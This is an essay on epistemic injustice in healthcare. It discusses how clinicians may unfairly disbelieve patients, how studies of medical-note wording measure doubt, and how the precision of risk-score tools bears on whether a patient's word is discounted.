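# Epistemic Injustice in Medicine and Data-Driven Decision Tools

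## What does it mean to wrong a patient as a knower?

Epistemic injustice is a wrong done to someone as a knower, a person who has knowledge and can pass it on. Miranda Fricker (2007) introduced the term in a book whose opening chapter, *Testimonial Injustice*, takes its main examples from fiction. An older man dismisses a woman's suspicion of murder as female intuition, and an all-white jury in 1930s Alabama refuses to believe a Black defendant. Philosophers of medicine have since applied the idea to patients. A patient's word is often the only evidence of how much something hurts, when a symptom began or how many tablets she took last night, and a clinician has to decide how far to trust it. Clinicians increasingly also have software that estimates some of these things from data.

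Epistemic injustice has two main forms. Testimonial injustice concerns how far a hearer believes a speaker. Hermeneutical injustice (from the Greek for interpretation) concerns whether people share the concepts they would need to understand what the speaker has been through. In *Epistemic solidarity in medicine and healthcare*, Mirjam Pot (2022) links testimonial injustice to who is speaking and hermeneutical injustice to how they express themselves.

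### Testimonial injustice, and doubts that are not unjust

A hearer does a speaker testimonial injustice by giving her less credibility than the evidence warrants because of prejudice about who she is. This shortfall is called a credibility deficit. Fricker is most concerned with deficits caused by identity prejudice, which is prejudice about a person's sex, race, class or other social identity and affects her across many settings, including clinics, courtrooms and job interviews. Fricker (2017), in *Evolving Concepts of Epistemic Injustice*, adds that the hearer must sincerely misjudge the speaker. Someone who knows a woman is telling the truth but tries to make others doubt her does her a different wrong.

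Kidd and Carel (2018), in *Healthcare Practice, Epistemic Injustice, and Naturalism*, quote a woman who had acute pain in her upper abdomen during the night, running through to her back. She wrote that "no one took the pain seriously." Staff implied that she was anxious and prescribed diazepam, a sedative, which had no effect. Her body had been changing fast, and she thought the pain quite likely had a physical cause.

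Her case certainly meets the definition's requirement of testimony, and she gave a reason for what she said. A credibility deficit looks probable, since the sedative's failure counted against anxiety and yet, by her account, the staff became less interested in her. But Kidd and Carel do not report what the staff found when they examined her, and a careful examination might have justified some of the doubt. Nothing suggests that anyone was pretending. On identity prejudice, Kidd and Carel say only that her being a woman "may" have made a psychological explanation easier to accept. That suspicion is reasonable, but one patient's story can't establish it, and in real cases the cause of a deficit will usually be harder to see than the deficit itself.

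Disbelief alone is not an injustice. Suppose a patient tells a doctor that she has used no opioids this week, and the doctor does not believe her.

If a laboratory swaps a patient's urine sample with someone else's, a doctor who has no reason to suspect a mix-up may read the positive result and disbelieve her truthful account. She may go home in pain, but the doctor has made an honest mistake. In Fricker's own example, a philosopher looks a man up online, takes him for a medic and discounts his opinion on a question of moral theory, when he is an ethicist who works in a medical department. Fricker calls this innocent error. She does not count it as testimonial injustice even if the search was hopelessly careless, because a stupid mistake does not insult the speaker as a knower. By that reasoning, a doctor who misreads the name on a test report may be negligent without doing the patient a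 testimonial injustice. Fricker grants that this is largely a matter of terminology, and that others may prefer to call it a weak form of the injustice.

Or perhaps the sample was hers, a more precise test confirmed it, and the pharmacy's records show that she collected an opioid on Tuesday. In that case, the doctor should doubt her. Fricker holds that a hearer should match a speaker's credibility to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth, which sometimes means lowering it. Havi Carel and Kidd (2014), in *Epistemic injustice in healthcare*, give the example of Munchausen syndrome, in which people feign or induce illness for complex psychological reasons. Doctors normally believe these patients at first and revise that belief only after repeated visits, contradictory findings or missing records, so if anything they believe them too much and for too long.

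In the remaining version there is no test. The doctor hears the patient's accent, assumes she is the sort of person who lies about drugs, and stops listening. This is testimonial injustice even if she is lying, because the doctor's judgment has to be assessed by the evidence available at the time, not by what later turned out to be true. Real doubts often combine evidence and prejudice. A doctor might respond to the same positive test by questioning a well-dressed patient gently and disbelieving a shabby one outright. The test justifies some doubt about both patients, but the extra doubt about the shabby one is unjust.

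The requirement of sincerity matters in medicine too. Kidd and Carel (2019), in *Pathocentric Epistemic Injustice and Conceptions of Health*, retell an episode from the memoir of Paul Kalanithi, a neurosurgeon with lung cancer. A resident physician refused to re-order a drug without which Kalanithi would be in excruciating pain within hours. Kalanithi thought the resident did not want to disturb a senior colleague at home. If that was his only reason, the resident believed Kalanithi and left him to suffer anyway, which is bad but is not a misjudgement of his credibility. But the resident also remarked that with anyone who was not a medic he would stop the drug and "make you prove it causes all this pain". That does sound like a credibility deficit, which he was ready to apply routinely to ordinary patients.

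Fricker assumes that prejudiced thinking is almost always blameworthy to some degree, even when it is ordinary and the misjudgement is sincere. Other philosophers dispute parts of the definition. Luzzi argues in *Testimonial Injustice Without Credibility Deficit (or Excess)* that a hearer can give a speaker exactly the credibility she merits and still do her a testimonial injustice. It is also unclear how a definition based on a hearer's prejudice applies to software, which has no prejudices in the everyday sense.

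### Hermeneutical injustice

In the late 1960s, Wendy Sanford first learnt about postnatal depression at a meeting where women compared their experiences. She later recalled that within forty-five minutes she saw that a combination of physiology and isolation had caused what she and her husband had been blaming on a "personal deficiency" of hers.

Nick Clanchy (2023), in *Whose Hermeneutical Marginalization?*, breaks Fricker's definition of hermeneutical injustice into four conditions, and Sanford's situation before the meeting seems to meet each of them:

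- She had an interest in making something about herself intelligible to someone. That someone was her husband and also Sanford herself, since the definition allows the two parties to be the same person.
- A gap in the shared stock of concepts defeated the attempt. Clanchy borrows a test from the philosopher Rachel Fraser for when a concept fits badly: the hearer draws conclusions from it that damage the speaker's interests, or fails to draw ones that would help. A phrase like "not coping" would have led a husband in the 1960s to conclude that his wife was falling short, and hardly to conclude that she was ill.
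- The gap resulted from hermeneutical marginalization, which means that some group had too little part in the practices that create and spread concepts. Clanchy lists journalism, politics, academia and law; medicine plainly belongs with them, and few women then held positions in it.
- Sanford belonged to the group in question.

Marginalization separates an injustice from bad luck. A patient whose disease nobody has yet described also lacks words for it and may suffer badly as a result, but if no group's exclusion explains the ignorance, no one has wronged her. Clanchy accepts this but would drop the requirement that the victim belong to the marginalized group. A man with a disease that medicine neglected because most of its sufferers are women could then have the same complaint as they do, which seems right.

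Sanford had no concept for her condition. According to Kidd and Carel (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and Illness*, most ill people have a different problem. Patients share concepts that let them describe what is happening to them well enough, but in lay terms that the professions with authority over medical knowledge do not recognise or respect.

The two injustices can reinforce each other. Carel and Kidd discuss patients with myalgic encephalomyelitis, also called chronic fatigue syndrome, who report pain, exhaustion and sensitivity to light and noise. Many physicians either do not recognise the condition or regard it as psychiatric, so they disbelieve the reports or reinterpret them. Carel and Kidd write that, in extreme cases, the authorities have placed children with the diagnosis in foster care or closed psychiatric units. The Polyphony's *Whose Body is it Anyway?* (2025) quotes the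 writer Maya Dusenbery on the same circle in women's health, where a lack of medical knowledge about women's bodies leads to doubt about their symptoms, and this doubt perpetuates the lack of knowledge.

### Why illness itself puts people at risk

Women and Black patients face a risk of prejudice outside the clinic as well as in it. Kidd and Carel claim that illness is also a source of risk in its own right, at least for people with long-term bodily illness, their main focus. They point partly to stereotypes and partly to the kinds of evidence that medicine prefers.

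The stereotypes portray ill people as confused, fragile, over-emotional or prone to moaning. Kidd and Carel describe two ways these stereotypes lower a patient's credibility. A clinician may assume in advance that ill people are incompetent witnesses and interpret everything they say accordingly. Or the clinician may suppose that illness dominates the patient's mind so completely that she cannot be objective about anything. Speaking clearly does not always help, because a listener can attribute a lucid account to the patient having a good day.

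One of Kidd and Carel's examples comes from a woman with a severe respiratory disease. She asked a professor whether long-term exposure to low oxygen could explain why her memory had rapidly become much worse. He laughed, said he had the same problem and sometimes could not remember his wife's name, and never gave her a proper answer. He treated her question as not worth taking up, which is not quite the same as disbelieving her. Kidd and Carel, following the philosopher Christopher Hookway, call this participatory prejudice: the assumption that someone has no sense of what is relevant.

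Elyn Saks's case is more serious. Saks, who has written a memoir of her psychiatric illness, went to an emergency room with what turned out to be a brain haemorrhage. When staff learned of her psychiatric history, they stopped looking for a diagnosis and sent her home, even though a friend who had seen her psychotic before insisted that this was different. This is much stronger evidence of a credibility deficit than the case of the abdominal pain. The staff had some reason to consider a psychiatric explanation, but a witness had told them specifically why it did not fit, and the later diagnosis showed that the friend was right.

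The argument about evidence has less to do with attitudes. Appointments are short, protocols are standard, and hospitals count what they can measure. Kidd and Carel cite a 1984 study of 74 office visits in which doctors first interrupted after eighteen seconds on average and let only 17 patients finish their opening statement. Interrupting patients doesn't mean disbelieving them, though, and a rushed doctor may interrupt everybody. Under these conditions, doctors use a scan or a blood count directly in the decision, but they tend to treat a description of what the illness is like as "subjective" or "anecdotal".

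Carel and Kidd trace this to health professionals' power to define the terms, decide who takes part in the discussion, and decide when a question is closed. They imagine a hospital committee that reviews physiotherapy and invites some patients with chronic rheumatic disease. The committee defines health as performing the exercises, although the patients care about being able to drive. The patients attend as observers, who can have an objection put on record but cannot vote. Their knowledge can make no difference even if nobody in the room thinks badly of them. Carel and Kidd accept that much of this professional authority is deserved. They think an expert should interpret a CT scan, but should not settle whether a patient dies at home or in hospital.

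Medicine has good reasons to prefer measurements to patients' reports, since memory is unreliable and fear and pain can distort what people say. Kidd and Carel concede that dementia, psychosis and some brain injuries make people less reliable, and that doctors usually understand some aspects of a disease better than the patient does. They object that clinicians too often judge patients by stereotype instead of as individuals. The memoirs, complaints and mailing-list replies they draw on are convincing evidence that this happens, but cannot establish how often. It is harder to say whether a rule that discounts a whole type of evidence wrongs the people who have no other type to offer. A clinician can prefer an X-ray to a description of pain without being prejudiced against the patient, but keeping to that rule starts to look unjust when the X-ray could not have shown the problem.

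### The harm to health and the harm to the knower

In the 1940s surgeons used curare as a general anaesthetic, although it paralyses the muscles without relieving pain. Patients lay quiet during surgery and afterwards complained bitterly that they had been conscious and in agony. Doctors did not believe them until a colleague underwent an elaborate test under the drug and confirmed their accounts. Carel and Kidd take the story from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who noted that most of the patients were infants and small children.

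These patients suffered two harms. They had surgery without pain relief, which began as an honest mistake about a drug. They also reported the fact that the surgeons most needed and could not observe themselves, and the surgeons gave it no weight until a doctor said the same. The surgeons accepted the doctor's report partly because it came from a planned test, which is better evidence than a complaint from a recovery bed. But the complaints were still evidence and should at least have prompted the test sooner.

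Either harm can occur without the other. The patient with the swapped urine sample may go home in pain even though nobody has wronged her as a knower. The woman whose question about her memory got a laugh was wronged even if no treatment would have helped. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* calls this harm intrinsic because it affects the value of a person's identity as a knower, regardless of its consequences.

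Kidd and Carel use an idea from the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus to explain how clinicians can question patients all day and still fail to treat them as knowers. Clinicians seek patients' testimony and depend on it to learn about symptoms and side effects, but they often exclude anything that might change the questions they ask, such as an account of living with the illness that challenges the medical view of it. The patient becomes an object of information, somewhere between a person and an instrument. Unlike a thermometer, a patient can object that the doctor is measuring the wrong thing, and being a knower includes having that objection considered.

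People who meet this treatment repeatedly may stop talking. One woman whom Carel and Kidd quote learnt that she needed an operation while she sat damp and half-naked in a gown that would not close. "I said nothing," she wrote. Others keep talking but become hesitant or upset, and Carel and Kidd point out that the doctor may take the hesitation as confirmation that the patient was a poor witness.

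### Decision tools and their errors

Pot warns that digital medicine could worsen these injustices if patients have to compete with technologies for credibility. The relevant technologies here are decision tools, meaning software that turns patient data into a score, label, summary or recommendation for a clinician. A risk score is a number that ranks or estimates how likely a patient is to have some future outcome, such as an opioid overdose in the next year, and is often calculated from past prescriptions and diagnoses. An image classifier labels a picture, for instance by marking an X-ray of the spine "fracture" or "no fracture". A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, and a hospital might use one to condense years of medical notes into a paragraph for a doctor to read before meeting the patient.

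Whether a tool's output justifies doubting a patient depends on how often the tool is wrong and whether its errors are false positives or false negatives. In a hypothetical example, a clinic runs a tool on 1,000 people to flag those likely to misuse a prescribed opioid within a year.

| | Go on to misuse the drug | Do not misuse the drug | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
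| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the population that has the outcome the tool is meant to predict (50 in 1,000, or 5%). Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of patients with the outcome whom the tool flags (40 of 50, or 80%). Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome (40 of 135, or about 30%).

A patient flagged by the tool has a 30% chance of misusing the drug. People easily confuse sensitivity with precision, so a clinician who hears that the tool "catches 80% of misuse" may think the chance is 80%. If all 135 flagged patients promise to take their tablets as prescribed, 95 of them will keep the promise. The flag raises the probability of misuse from 5% to 30%, which can justify a few more questions but not treating the patient's word as worthless.

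Precision also depends on where the clinic uses the tool. Besides the base rate and the sensitivity, the calculation needs the false alarm rate, which is the share of patients without the outcome whom the tool flags anyway (here 95 of 950, or 10%):

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

If the same tool, with the same sensitivity and false alarm rate, is used in a clinic where only 1% of patients misuse the drug, it flags 8 people correctly and 99 wrongly, so its precision falls to about 7%. In a clinic where 20% misuse the drug, it flags 160 correctly and 80 wrongly, and its precision rises to 67%, although the flag on the screen looks the same in both clinics.

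## Are patients disbelieved unfairly, and how would anyone know?

Black patients in the United States often report that doctors do not believe them. *Perspectives of Black Patients on Racism within Emergency Care* (Agarwal, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) gathered accounts from Black patients treated in an emergency department, many of whom mistrusted medicine and had expected racism before they arrived. According to *Black Patients Feel Dismissed and Skeptical After Their Experiences in the ED*, a summary from the researchers' institute, Penn LDI, participants also described doctors dismissing their concerns and handling their pain poorly.

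Patients can tell researchers that a doctor dismissed their concerns, but they usually don't know whether the doctor believed them, because doctors rarely tell a patient that they think she is lying or confused. Some researchers have therefore looked for signs of doubt in the notes that doctors write for one another.

### Signs of doubt in medical notes

Mary Catherine Beach and Somnath Saha, of Johns Hopkins University, began with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain. According to Hopkins Medicine's *Physicians More Likely to Doubt Black Patients* (2021), they noticed that doctors and nurses were signalling disbelief in these patients' records, and wondered whether other patients met the same treatment. With a linguist and a computer scientist, they turned to an internal medicine clinic, where a close reading of 600 notes yielded three signs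 of disbelief:

- quotation marks around the patient's words, as in: had a "reaction" to the medication
- judgment words such as "claims" or "insists"
- evidentials, which present the patient's experience as hearsay ("she says she has a headache" instead of "she has a headache").

In *Testimonial Injustice: Linguistic Bias in the Medical Records of Black Patients and Women*, Beach, Saha and colleagues (2021) then used software to search for these signs in the clinic's other notes from 2017. The sample contained 9,251 notes by 165 physicians about 3,374 patients, of whom 74% were Black and 58% were women.

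Notes about Black patients were more likely than notes about White patients to contain at least one quotation (odds ratio 1.48, 95% confidence interval 1.20 to 1.83). An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. If 20% of notes about White patients contained a quotation, for example, an odds ratio of 1.48 would mean that 27% of notes about Black patients did. Notes about Black patients were also more likely to contain at least one judgment word, the plainest expression of doubt, though the interval only just excludes 1 (odds ratio 1.25, 1.02 to 1.53). They also contained more evidentials (regression coefficient 0.32, 0.17 to 0.47).

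The evidence about women is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Notes about women had higher odds of containing a quotation than notes about men (odds ratio 1.22, confidence interval 1.05 to 1.44), but the two did not differ in judgment words or evidentials. Quotation marks are hard to interpret, since a doctor may just want to keep the patient's exact words.

Evidentials are even harder to interpret. Lee, Aysola and colleagues (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt*, searched 54,936 hospital admission notes for thirteen terms and found at least one in 71% of them. The terms included even "endorses", along with "reports" and "denies", which each appeared in about 42% of notes. Doctors have written "denies" for nearly two hundred years, and "denies chest pain" usually means only that the patient said she had none. "Claims", which does sound sceptical,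 appeared in 0.27% of notes.

Still, notes about Black patients had higher odds of containing one of the terms (odds ratio 1.21, 1.14 to 1.28), after adjustment for age, insurance, other illnesses and several other factors. Lee and colleagues also counted words like "a" and "the", which should vary with race only if doctors write differently about Black patients in general. They found no association, which makes a general difference in writing style a less likely explanation. But this doesn't show that doctors who write "reports" disbelieve the patient.

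### Thirteen million notes

In their next study, *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, the Johns Hopkins researchers (Beach, Harrigian and colleagues, 2025) stopped treating quotations and evidentials as signs of disbelief, because doctors so often use them without meaning any doubt. They looked only for explicit wording, and separated doubts about a patient's sincerity from doubts about competence. They counted words like "claims", "insists", "adamant", "malingering" and "drug seeking" as doubts about sincerity, and "poor historian", which doctors write when they cannot get a clear account of the illness from a patient, as doubt about competence. They also counted the compliment "good historian".

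Whether such a word casts doubt on the patient depends on context. "He insists he has stopped drinking" does, whereas "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist" only makes him sound demanding. Reviewers sorted 2,337 excerpts by hand, and the researchers used these to train a model that made the distinction with 92% accuracy. They then applied the model to 13,065,081 notes, written between 2016 and 2023 by 12,027 clinicians about 1,537,587 patients. The notes came from emergency medicine, internal medicine, surgery, and obstetrics and gynaecology in one five-hospital health system.

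Explicit doubt was rare. Wording that undermined a patient's credibility appeared in 0.82% of the notes, and wording that supported it appeared in 0.26%. The odds ratios below compare each group with White patients and are adjusted for age, gender, insurance, interpreter use, diagnoses of substance use disorder and severe mental illness, clinician type and department.

| Patients | Any doubt | Doubt about sincerity | Doubt about competence | Support for competence |
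|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Black | 1.29 | 1.16 | 1.50 | 0.82 |
| Hispanic | 0.99* | 0.88 | 1.20 | 0.95* |
| Asian | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.95* | 1.30 |

\* The 95% confidence interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with no difference.

The result for Black patients is consistent across the columns and, in a sample this large, very unlikely to be chance. The absolute difference is small. Before adjustment, about 11 per 1,000 notes about Black patients contained explicit doubt, against about 7 per 1,000 for White patients. Beach and colleagues think doctors convey much more doubt in subtler ways. That is plausible, but counting explicit words doesn't measure how much more.

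Clinicians were less likely to question Hispanic patients' honesty but more likely to call them poor historians. Language may be part of the reason, since 41% of the notes about Hispanic patients recorded an interpreter. If so, "poor historian" might reflect the hospital's failure to make conversation possible. Clinicians expressed less doubt about Asian patients than about White patients, and praised them more. Beach and colleagues suggest that clinicians may expect a worse account from people they perceive as foreign, and so remark on a good one.

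The terms "drug seeking" and "narcotic seeking" were less common in notes about Black patients than in notes about everyone else, although every other group of doubting terms was more common. Beach and colleagues suspect that clinicians avoid these phrases because they know the racial stereotype. This may be right, but if a higher rate of a damning phrase indicates bias and a lower rate indicates that clinicians are hiding it, the rate is not much use as a measure of what clinicians believe. The researchers acknowledge this, and say that their data cannot explain the result.

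The odds ratio for Black patients was 1.55 before any adjustment, 1.46 after adjustment for demographics, and 1.29 after further adjustment for diagnoses, department and type of clinician. If patients with a substance use disorder do more often give inaccurate accounts of their drug use, it makes sense to adjust for that diagnosis. But the diagnosis is also a clinician's judgment. If clinicians apply it too readily to Black patients, adjusting for it removes some of the bias the study was meant to find.

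### Illnesses without a confirming test

Doctors diagnose chronic fatigue syndrome largely from what patients tell them, because no blood test or scan in general use confirms it. The same is true of fibromyalgia, a condition of widespread pain that affects more women than men. In *A reply to "Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare"*, Byrne, Carel and colleagues (2026) call fibromyalgia "under-explained" because there are several competing accounts of how it arises and its symptoms are so varied that they can bewilder both patients and clinicians.

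Most of the evidence about how doctors treat such patients comes from interviews, memoirs and complaints. Byrne and colleagues cite work on chronic pain in which some patients take great care to appear credible, while others hold information back. Interviews suit this question because only the patient knows what she decided not to say. They can also show that people who have never met have had the same kind of encounter. But an interviewer who hears only the patient doesn't know what the doctor believed or what else was in the file, and people who volunteer to talk about being dismissed are unlikely to be typical.

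Surveys can reach more people. Byrne and colleagues describe a large online questionnaire in Norway, in which patients who reported more epistemic injustice also reported much more loneliness and depression, and less social support. Disbelief could isolate people, but it is about as plausible that depressed patients remember brusque appointments more bitterly, or that severe illness causes both the depression and the difficult appointments. The correlation doesn't show which explanation is right. A survey with a properly random sample could establish how many patients *feel* disbelieved, which would be worth knowing, but not how many are disbelieved unfairly.

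Researchers can also use an attitude scale to ask clinicians whether they would attribute a physical symptom, such as chest pain, to a patient's mental illness. Byrne and colleagues say that if many clinicians agree they would, this could be evidence of at least a risk of testimonial injustice. But clinicians' answers on a questionnaire may not match what they do when a patient with schizophrenia arrives with chest pain.

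With contested illnesses, it is often unclear what the doctor is supposed to have disbelieved. Suppose a woman says that a short walk leaves her exhausted for three days, and that a virus caused this. Her doctor may believe her about the exhaustion but doubt that a virus caused it. She may well go home feeling disbelieved, although he doubted only her explanation. Or he may not know how to interpret the exhaustion because medicine has no good account of it. Eleanor Byrne argued in earlier work on chronic fatigue syndrome that some supposed testimonial injustices are better explained as hermeneutical problems of this sort. If she is right, a count of patients who felt dismissed would include several different wrongs, as well as some encounters in which nobody did anything wrong.

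### Do the cases show prejudice?

In 2014 Carel and Kidd described a woman whom a doctor was stitching just after she had given birth. She said that it really hurt, and nobody answered. When she called out again and asked whether he was using an anaesthetic, he calmly replied that there was no need, as he was nearly finished. Carel and Kidd thought that her pain either did not register with him or did not seem worth a response.

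Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen (2025) suggest in *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare* that the doctor may have believed her completely. A local anaesthetic is painful and would have needed at least two injections, so with one stitch to go, he may have decided that the injections would hurt more than the stitch. In that case he should have explained his decision, but he did not misjudge her credibility. A philosopher makes the same point in Cardiff University's *Testimonial injustice in healthcare* (2023), using the example of a patient who asks for painkillers while a doctor stitches a cut wrist. A patient who is believed may still not feel listened to, because a doctor who believes her but doesn't say so may look just like one who doesn't believe her. The two problems also need different remedies, since training doctors to communicate better will not remove a prejudice.

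A clinician who believes a patient but does nothing can also wrong her, in a different way. *Inaudible and invisible* (2026), a paper on the recognition of pain, discusses two proposals along these lines. The philosopher Wiggleton-Little holds that some clinicians who dismiss pain lack the motivation to respond to it, a problem that explanations based on credibility miss. De Souza Campos and De Luca-Noronha describe "inquisitive inertia", a disinclination to ask questions that would bring out a fuller account. The doctor with the needle might be guilty of either without thinking that the woman was exaggerating.

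Byrne and colleagues answer that a doctor can have a sensible conscious reason and still be unconsciously prejudiced. The doctor may have told himself that the injections weren't worth it while assuming, without noticing, that women exaggerate pain after childbirth. That assumption might even be part of the standard procedure he had learnt. They are right that people often misread their own motives, but this shows only that prejudice is possible, which Nielsen and colleagues never denied. Nobody seems to have asked the doctor why he went on, or the woman whether she thought he believed her.

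Nielsen and colleagues list nine claims that recur in the literature, including that epistemic injustice is common in healthcare and that clinicians often see patients as moaners or "drama queens". They found no study that had tested any of these claims. Carel and Kidd originally acknowledged the lack of evidence, but later writers cited their papers as evidence. Nielsen and colleagues argue that this has produced a "straw clinician" who holds whatever prejudices the theory requires. They add that the field has never settled how to tell whether an injustice has occurred. Some writers rely on the patient's complaint alone, others on an observer's description alone, and it is unclear what should happen when the two conflict.

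This is a fair description of much of the philosophical work, but less fair of the research as a whole. In November 2025, Nielsen and colleagues repeated in *A Critical Perspective on Research on Epistemic Injustice in Healthcare* that they could not identify any empirical study examining or supporting the core claims. By then, Beach and Saha had published a study with testimonial injustice in its title, and the analysis of thirteen million notes had been out for three months. Nielsen and colleagues do not discuss either study. More surprisingly, Byrne and colleagues do not discuss them in their defence of the field.

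The studies of notes would not have satisfied the critics, however. When Saha faced the objection that the wording is harmless habit, he asked why a harmless habit should differ by race. His question rightly shifts some of the burden of proof onto anyone who thinks the pattern means nothing. Prejudice could explain the difference, but so could other things. For example, a doctor may write "reports" more often about patients whose earlier records are in another hospital, because their own word is all she has. Lee and colleagues themselves say that the wording may not reflect clinicians' attitudes, conscious or unconscious, and that nobody has yet settled whether it conveys doubt to the next reader. Language models, as well as colleagues, may now be reading these notes.

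### When doubt is part of the job

Carel and Kidd quote a doctor who complained that patients say irrelevant things like "when I eat lettuce my elbow hurts". He said he had to listen for the important parts and ignore the rest. Nielsen and colleagues agree with him. They argue that deciding what matters medically takes expertise, and that a doctor does not misjudge a patient by deliberately setting aside a remark as irrelevant.

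Lettuce was a poor example of an irrelevant detail. Byrne and colleagues point out that leafy vegetables contain a lot of nickel and can bring on joint pain in people with systemic nickel allergy syndrome. More women than men have the condition. Byrne and colleagues think sexism helps explain why medicine knows so little about illnesses like this one, so a doctor may dismiss the remark in good faith because of an injustice that happened long before the appointment. The example shows that a confident judgment of irrelevance can be wrong, but the claim that sexism explains this particular gap in knowledge is historical and needs its own evidence. Most elbow pain after eating lettuce probably has nothing to do with nickel, though the doctor could quickly ask whether it happens every time.

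Psychiatrists have to doubt their patients more often than most doctors do, and the argument over unfair disbelief has been sharper in psychiatry. In *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry*, Crichton, Carel and Kidd (2017) argue that people with mental disorders are even more vulnerable to epistemic injustice than people with bodily illness. In one of their cases, a man said he was related to the Soviet leader, and staff mistook this true claim for a delusion.

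In *Epistemic injustice and the psychiatrist*, Kious, Lewis and Kim (2023) reply that a few cases cannot show what psychiatrists usually do, and that some of the cases are honest mistakes about improbable claims. They describe a depressed patient in an emergency room who denies any recent suicide attempt but has a nearly toxic level of acetaminophen (paracetamol) in his blood and abrasions around his neck. A psychiatrist who simply believed him would be failing him.

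Kious and colleagues accept that racial and gender bias is well documented in medicine and that doctors should correct it. They think a psychiatric diagnosis is different because psychosis can affect whether a belief is accurate, whereas race has no bearing on whether someone knows she is in pain. They worry that psychiatrists who fear accusations of injustice will feel obliged to act as though they believe everything patients tell them.

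Advocates of epistemic justice in psychiatry do not seem to want clinicians to believe whatever patients say. Aftab (2023), in *Epistemic justice is an essential component of good psychiatric care*, says that clinicians should give each belief the credence it merits, and that injustice begins when they depart from their usual standards for a marginalized group. His example is a psychiatric patient with a serious physical complaint whom doctors send away with a diagnosis of anxiety, much as happened to Elyn Saks. Kidd, Spencer and Harris (2023), in *Epistemic Injustice Should Matter to Psychiatrists*, likewise say that the aim is to stop a diagnosis from influencing how everything a patient says is interpreted.

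The two sides agree, then, about the suicidal patient. They disagree about cases like that of J.N., a woman with psychosis whose doctors mistook her well-founded fears about her marriage for delusions. Kious and colleagues consider the error understandable because she was psychotic and her claim seemed unlikely. Kidd and colleagues make a strong point in reply, which is that the doctors relied on her husband, who told them that her accusations were delusional. He was not ill, which was some reason to trust him, but he was also the person she was accusing. A doctor who discounted her word because of her illness but ignored his interest in being believed was applying a double standard. The published case does not show whether prejudice was the reason.

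Kious and colleagues also ask what the concept of epistemic injustice adds when good practice already requires psychiatrists to check records and speak to relatives. Kidd and colleagues answer that complaints have persisted despite those standards. In a later essay, *What does epistemic justice add to good clinical practice?*, Aftab adds that good practice is not fixed and has no authoritative manual. Both answers concern the concept's usefulness, and the concept could be useful even if the injustice were rare.

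Measuring how common epistemic injustice is in healthcare requires numbers. Færge, Muldtofte and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing epistemic injustice in healthcare*, object that demanding large quantitative studies first repeats an old hierarchy, in which suffering counts as real only when someone turns it into data. Byrne and colleagues agree that the field needs more evidence, but would draw it from archives, interviews and case studies as well as surveys. This seems right for a single patient, since no one needs a survey to find out that the doctors were wrong about Saks. But Carel and Kidd wrote that epistemic injustice is "a common, possibly pervasive, feature of healthcare", and no number of well-chosen cases can support that claim. Byrne and colleagues also mention the hundreds of publications that have taken up the idea, but these show that it appeals to researchers, not that the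 injustice is common.

### From a difference to a deficit

To find a credibility deficit, a study has to measure both how much clinicians believe a patient and how well the evidence supports what she says. The studies of medical notes use wording as a rough indicator of belief, but they did not check whether the patients were right, for example whether those who "claimed" to have taken their tablets had taken them.

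In some cases, researchers could check whether patients are disbelieved unfairly. For example, they could ask clinicians after every appointment how likely it was that the patient had taken her tablets as she said, and then measure the drug in her blood. The table gives invented results for two groups of patients at four clinics.

| Clinic | Group | Clinicians' average estimate | Patients whose blood test agreed with them | Gap |
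|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| North | 1 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| North | 2 | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| South | 1 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| South | 2 | 60% | 80% | −20 points |
| East | 1 | 80% | 60% | +20 points |
| East | 2 | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| West | 1 | 60% | 80% | −20 points |
| West | 2 | 60% | 80% | −20 points |

At North, South and East, clinicians believe group 2 less than group 1, by the same amount. Group 2 suffers a deficit only at South. At North the difference matches a real difference in accuracy, and at East it arises because clinicians believe group 1 too readily. Even if notes reflected belief perfectly, a study of notes would find the same pattern at all three. It would find no difference between the groups at West, because clinicians there underrate everybody equally. Similarly, comparing Black patients with White patients, or women with men, cannot detect a deficit that all patients share, such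 as the loss of credibility that Kidd and Carel attribute to illness itself.

Averages can also hide an injustice. A clinician at North might write down 60% for every member of group 2 without listening to any of them, and be right on average. But a woman in that group whose pharmacy records show that she collected every prescription on time deserves a higher estimate. Researchers would therefore have to compare estimates for patients with similar evidence in their favour and see whether group membership still made a difference. They would also have to ask for the estimate before the blood result came back, because testimonial injustice depends on the evidence the clinician had at the time.

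A deficit of this kind could have causes other than prejudice. Clinicians might underrate group 2 because those patients get shorter appointments, or because the clinic has too few interpreters. Researchers can test for prejudice more directly with an experiment. They could show clinicians the same recorded statement and test results, randomly vary only the patient's race, sex or diagnosis, and ask how likely the statement is to be true. If the answers differed, the characteristic that was varied would be the reason. A difference by race would be strong evidence of prejudice, provided race has no bearing on whether the statement is true. A difference by diagnosis of psychosis would not be enough, because the diagnosis may be legitimately relevant to whether the statement is true, and the researchers would again need to know how often such statements turn out to be true. Clinicians may also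 be more careful in an experiment than at the end of a night shift.

Nielsen and colleagues want studies to cover both the patient's experience and the clinician's bias. They recommend starting with interviews and working towards a validated scale, perhaps borrowing from research on implicit bias. Byrne and colleagues note that the best-known test in that field, the Implicit Association Test, still draws criticism after twenty years because it correlates weakly with behaviour. Asking clinicians how likely a patient's statement is to be true seems a better place to start, since it at least measures belief in what the patient said.

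Unfair disbelief is hardest to identify when patients report pain or fatigue, because no blood test can show whether they are right. Sometimes confirmation comes later. A woman whose doctors think she is exaggerating her period pain may turn out to have endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere. Researchers could then check what her doctors wrote before the diagnosis. They would also have to include women who described the same pain but whose examinations found nothing, because looking only at confirmed cases would make every early doubt seem unreasonable. Even so, a clear examination would not prove that those women had no pain. For chronic fatigue syndrome, there is usually no later confirmation. An experiment could still find that doctors believe a man more than a woman when both describe exhaustion in the same words, but it would not show whether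 doctors believed either of them enough.

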